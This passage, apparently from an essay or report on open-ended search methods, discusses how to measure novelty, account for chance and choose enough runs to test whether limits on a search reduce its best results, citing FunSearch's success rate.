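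Novelty needs more than one measure. *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (2026), which reports experiments on the Genesis platform, measures how crowded the space around each behaviour is, using its ten nearest neighbours. This measure takes little computation, but it could reward behaviour that is merely odd. Human judges could also rate whether each result is useful, without knowing which version produced it. The researchers should also check whether the limits would have blocked the best results of the unrestricted version. That would be the most direct estimate of what the search loses because of the limits.

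Chance makes all these comparisons harder. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running a search for a while, then splitting it into several copies that continue with different random choices. If the copies produce very different results, a difference between two versions with different limits may also be due to chance.

The test would also need many runs. FunSearch found the 512-point set in 4 of 140 runs. At that rate, researchers would need 104 runs of each version to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. FunSearch's own comparison of its parts used five runs per version. With only five runs, a version would have no successes about 87% of the time, even if the limits did no harm.
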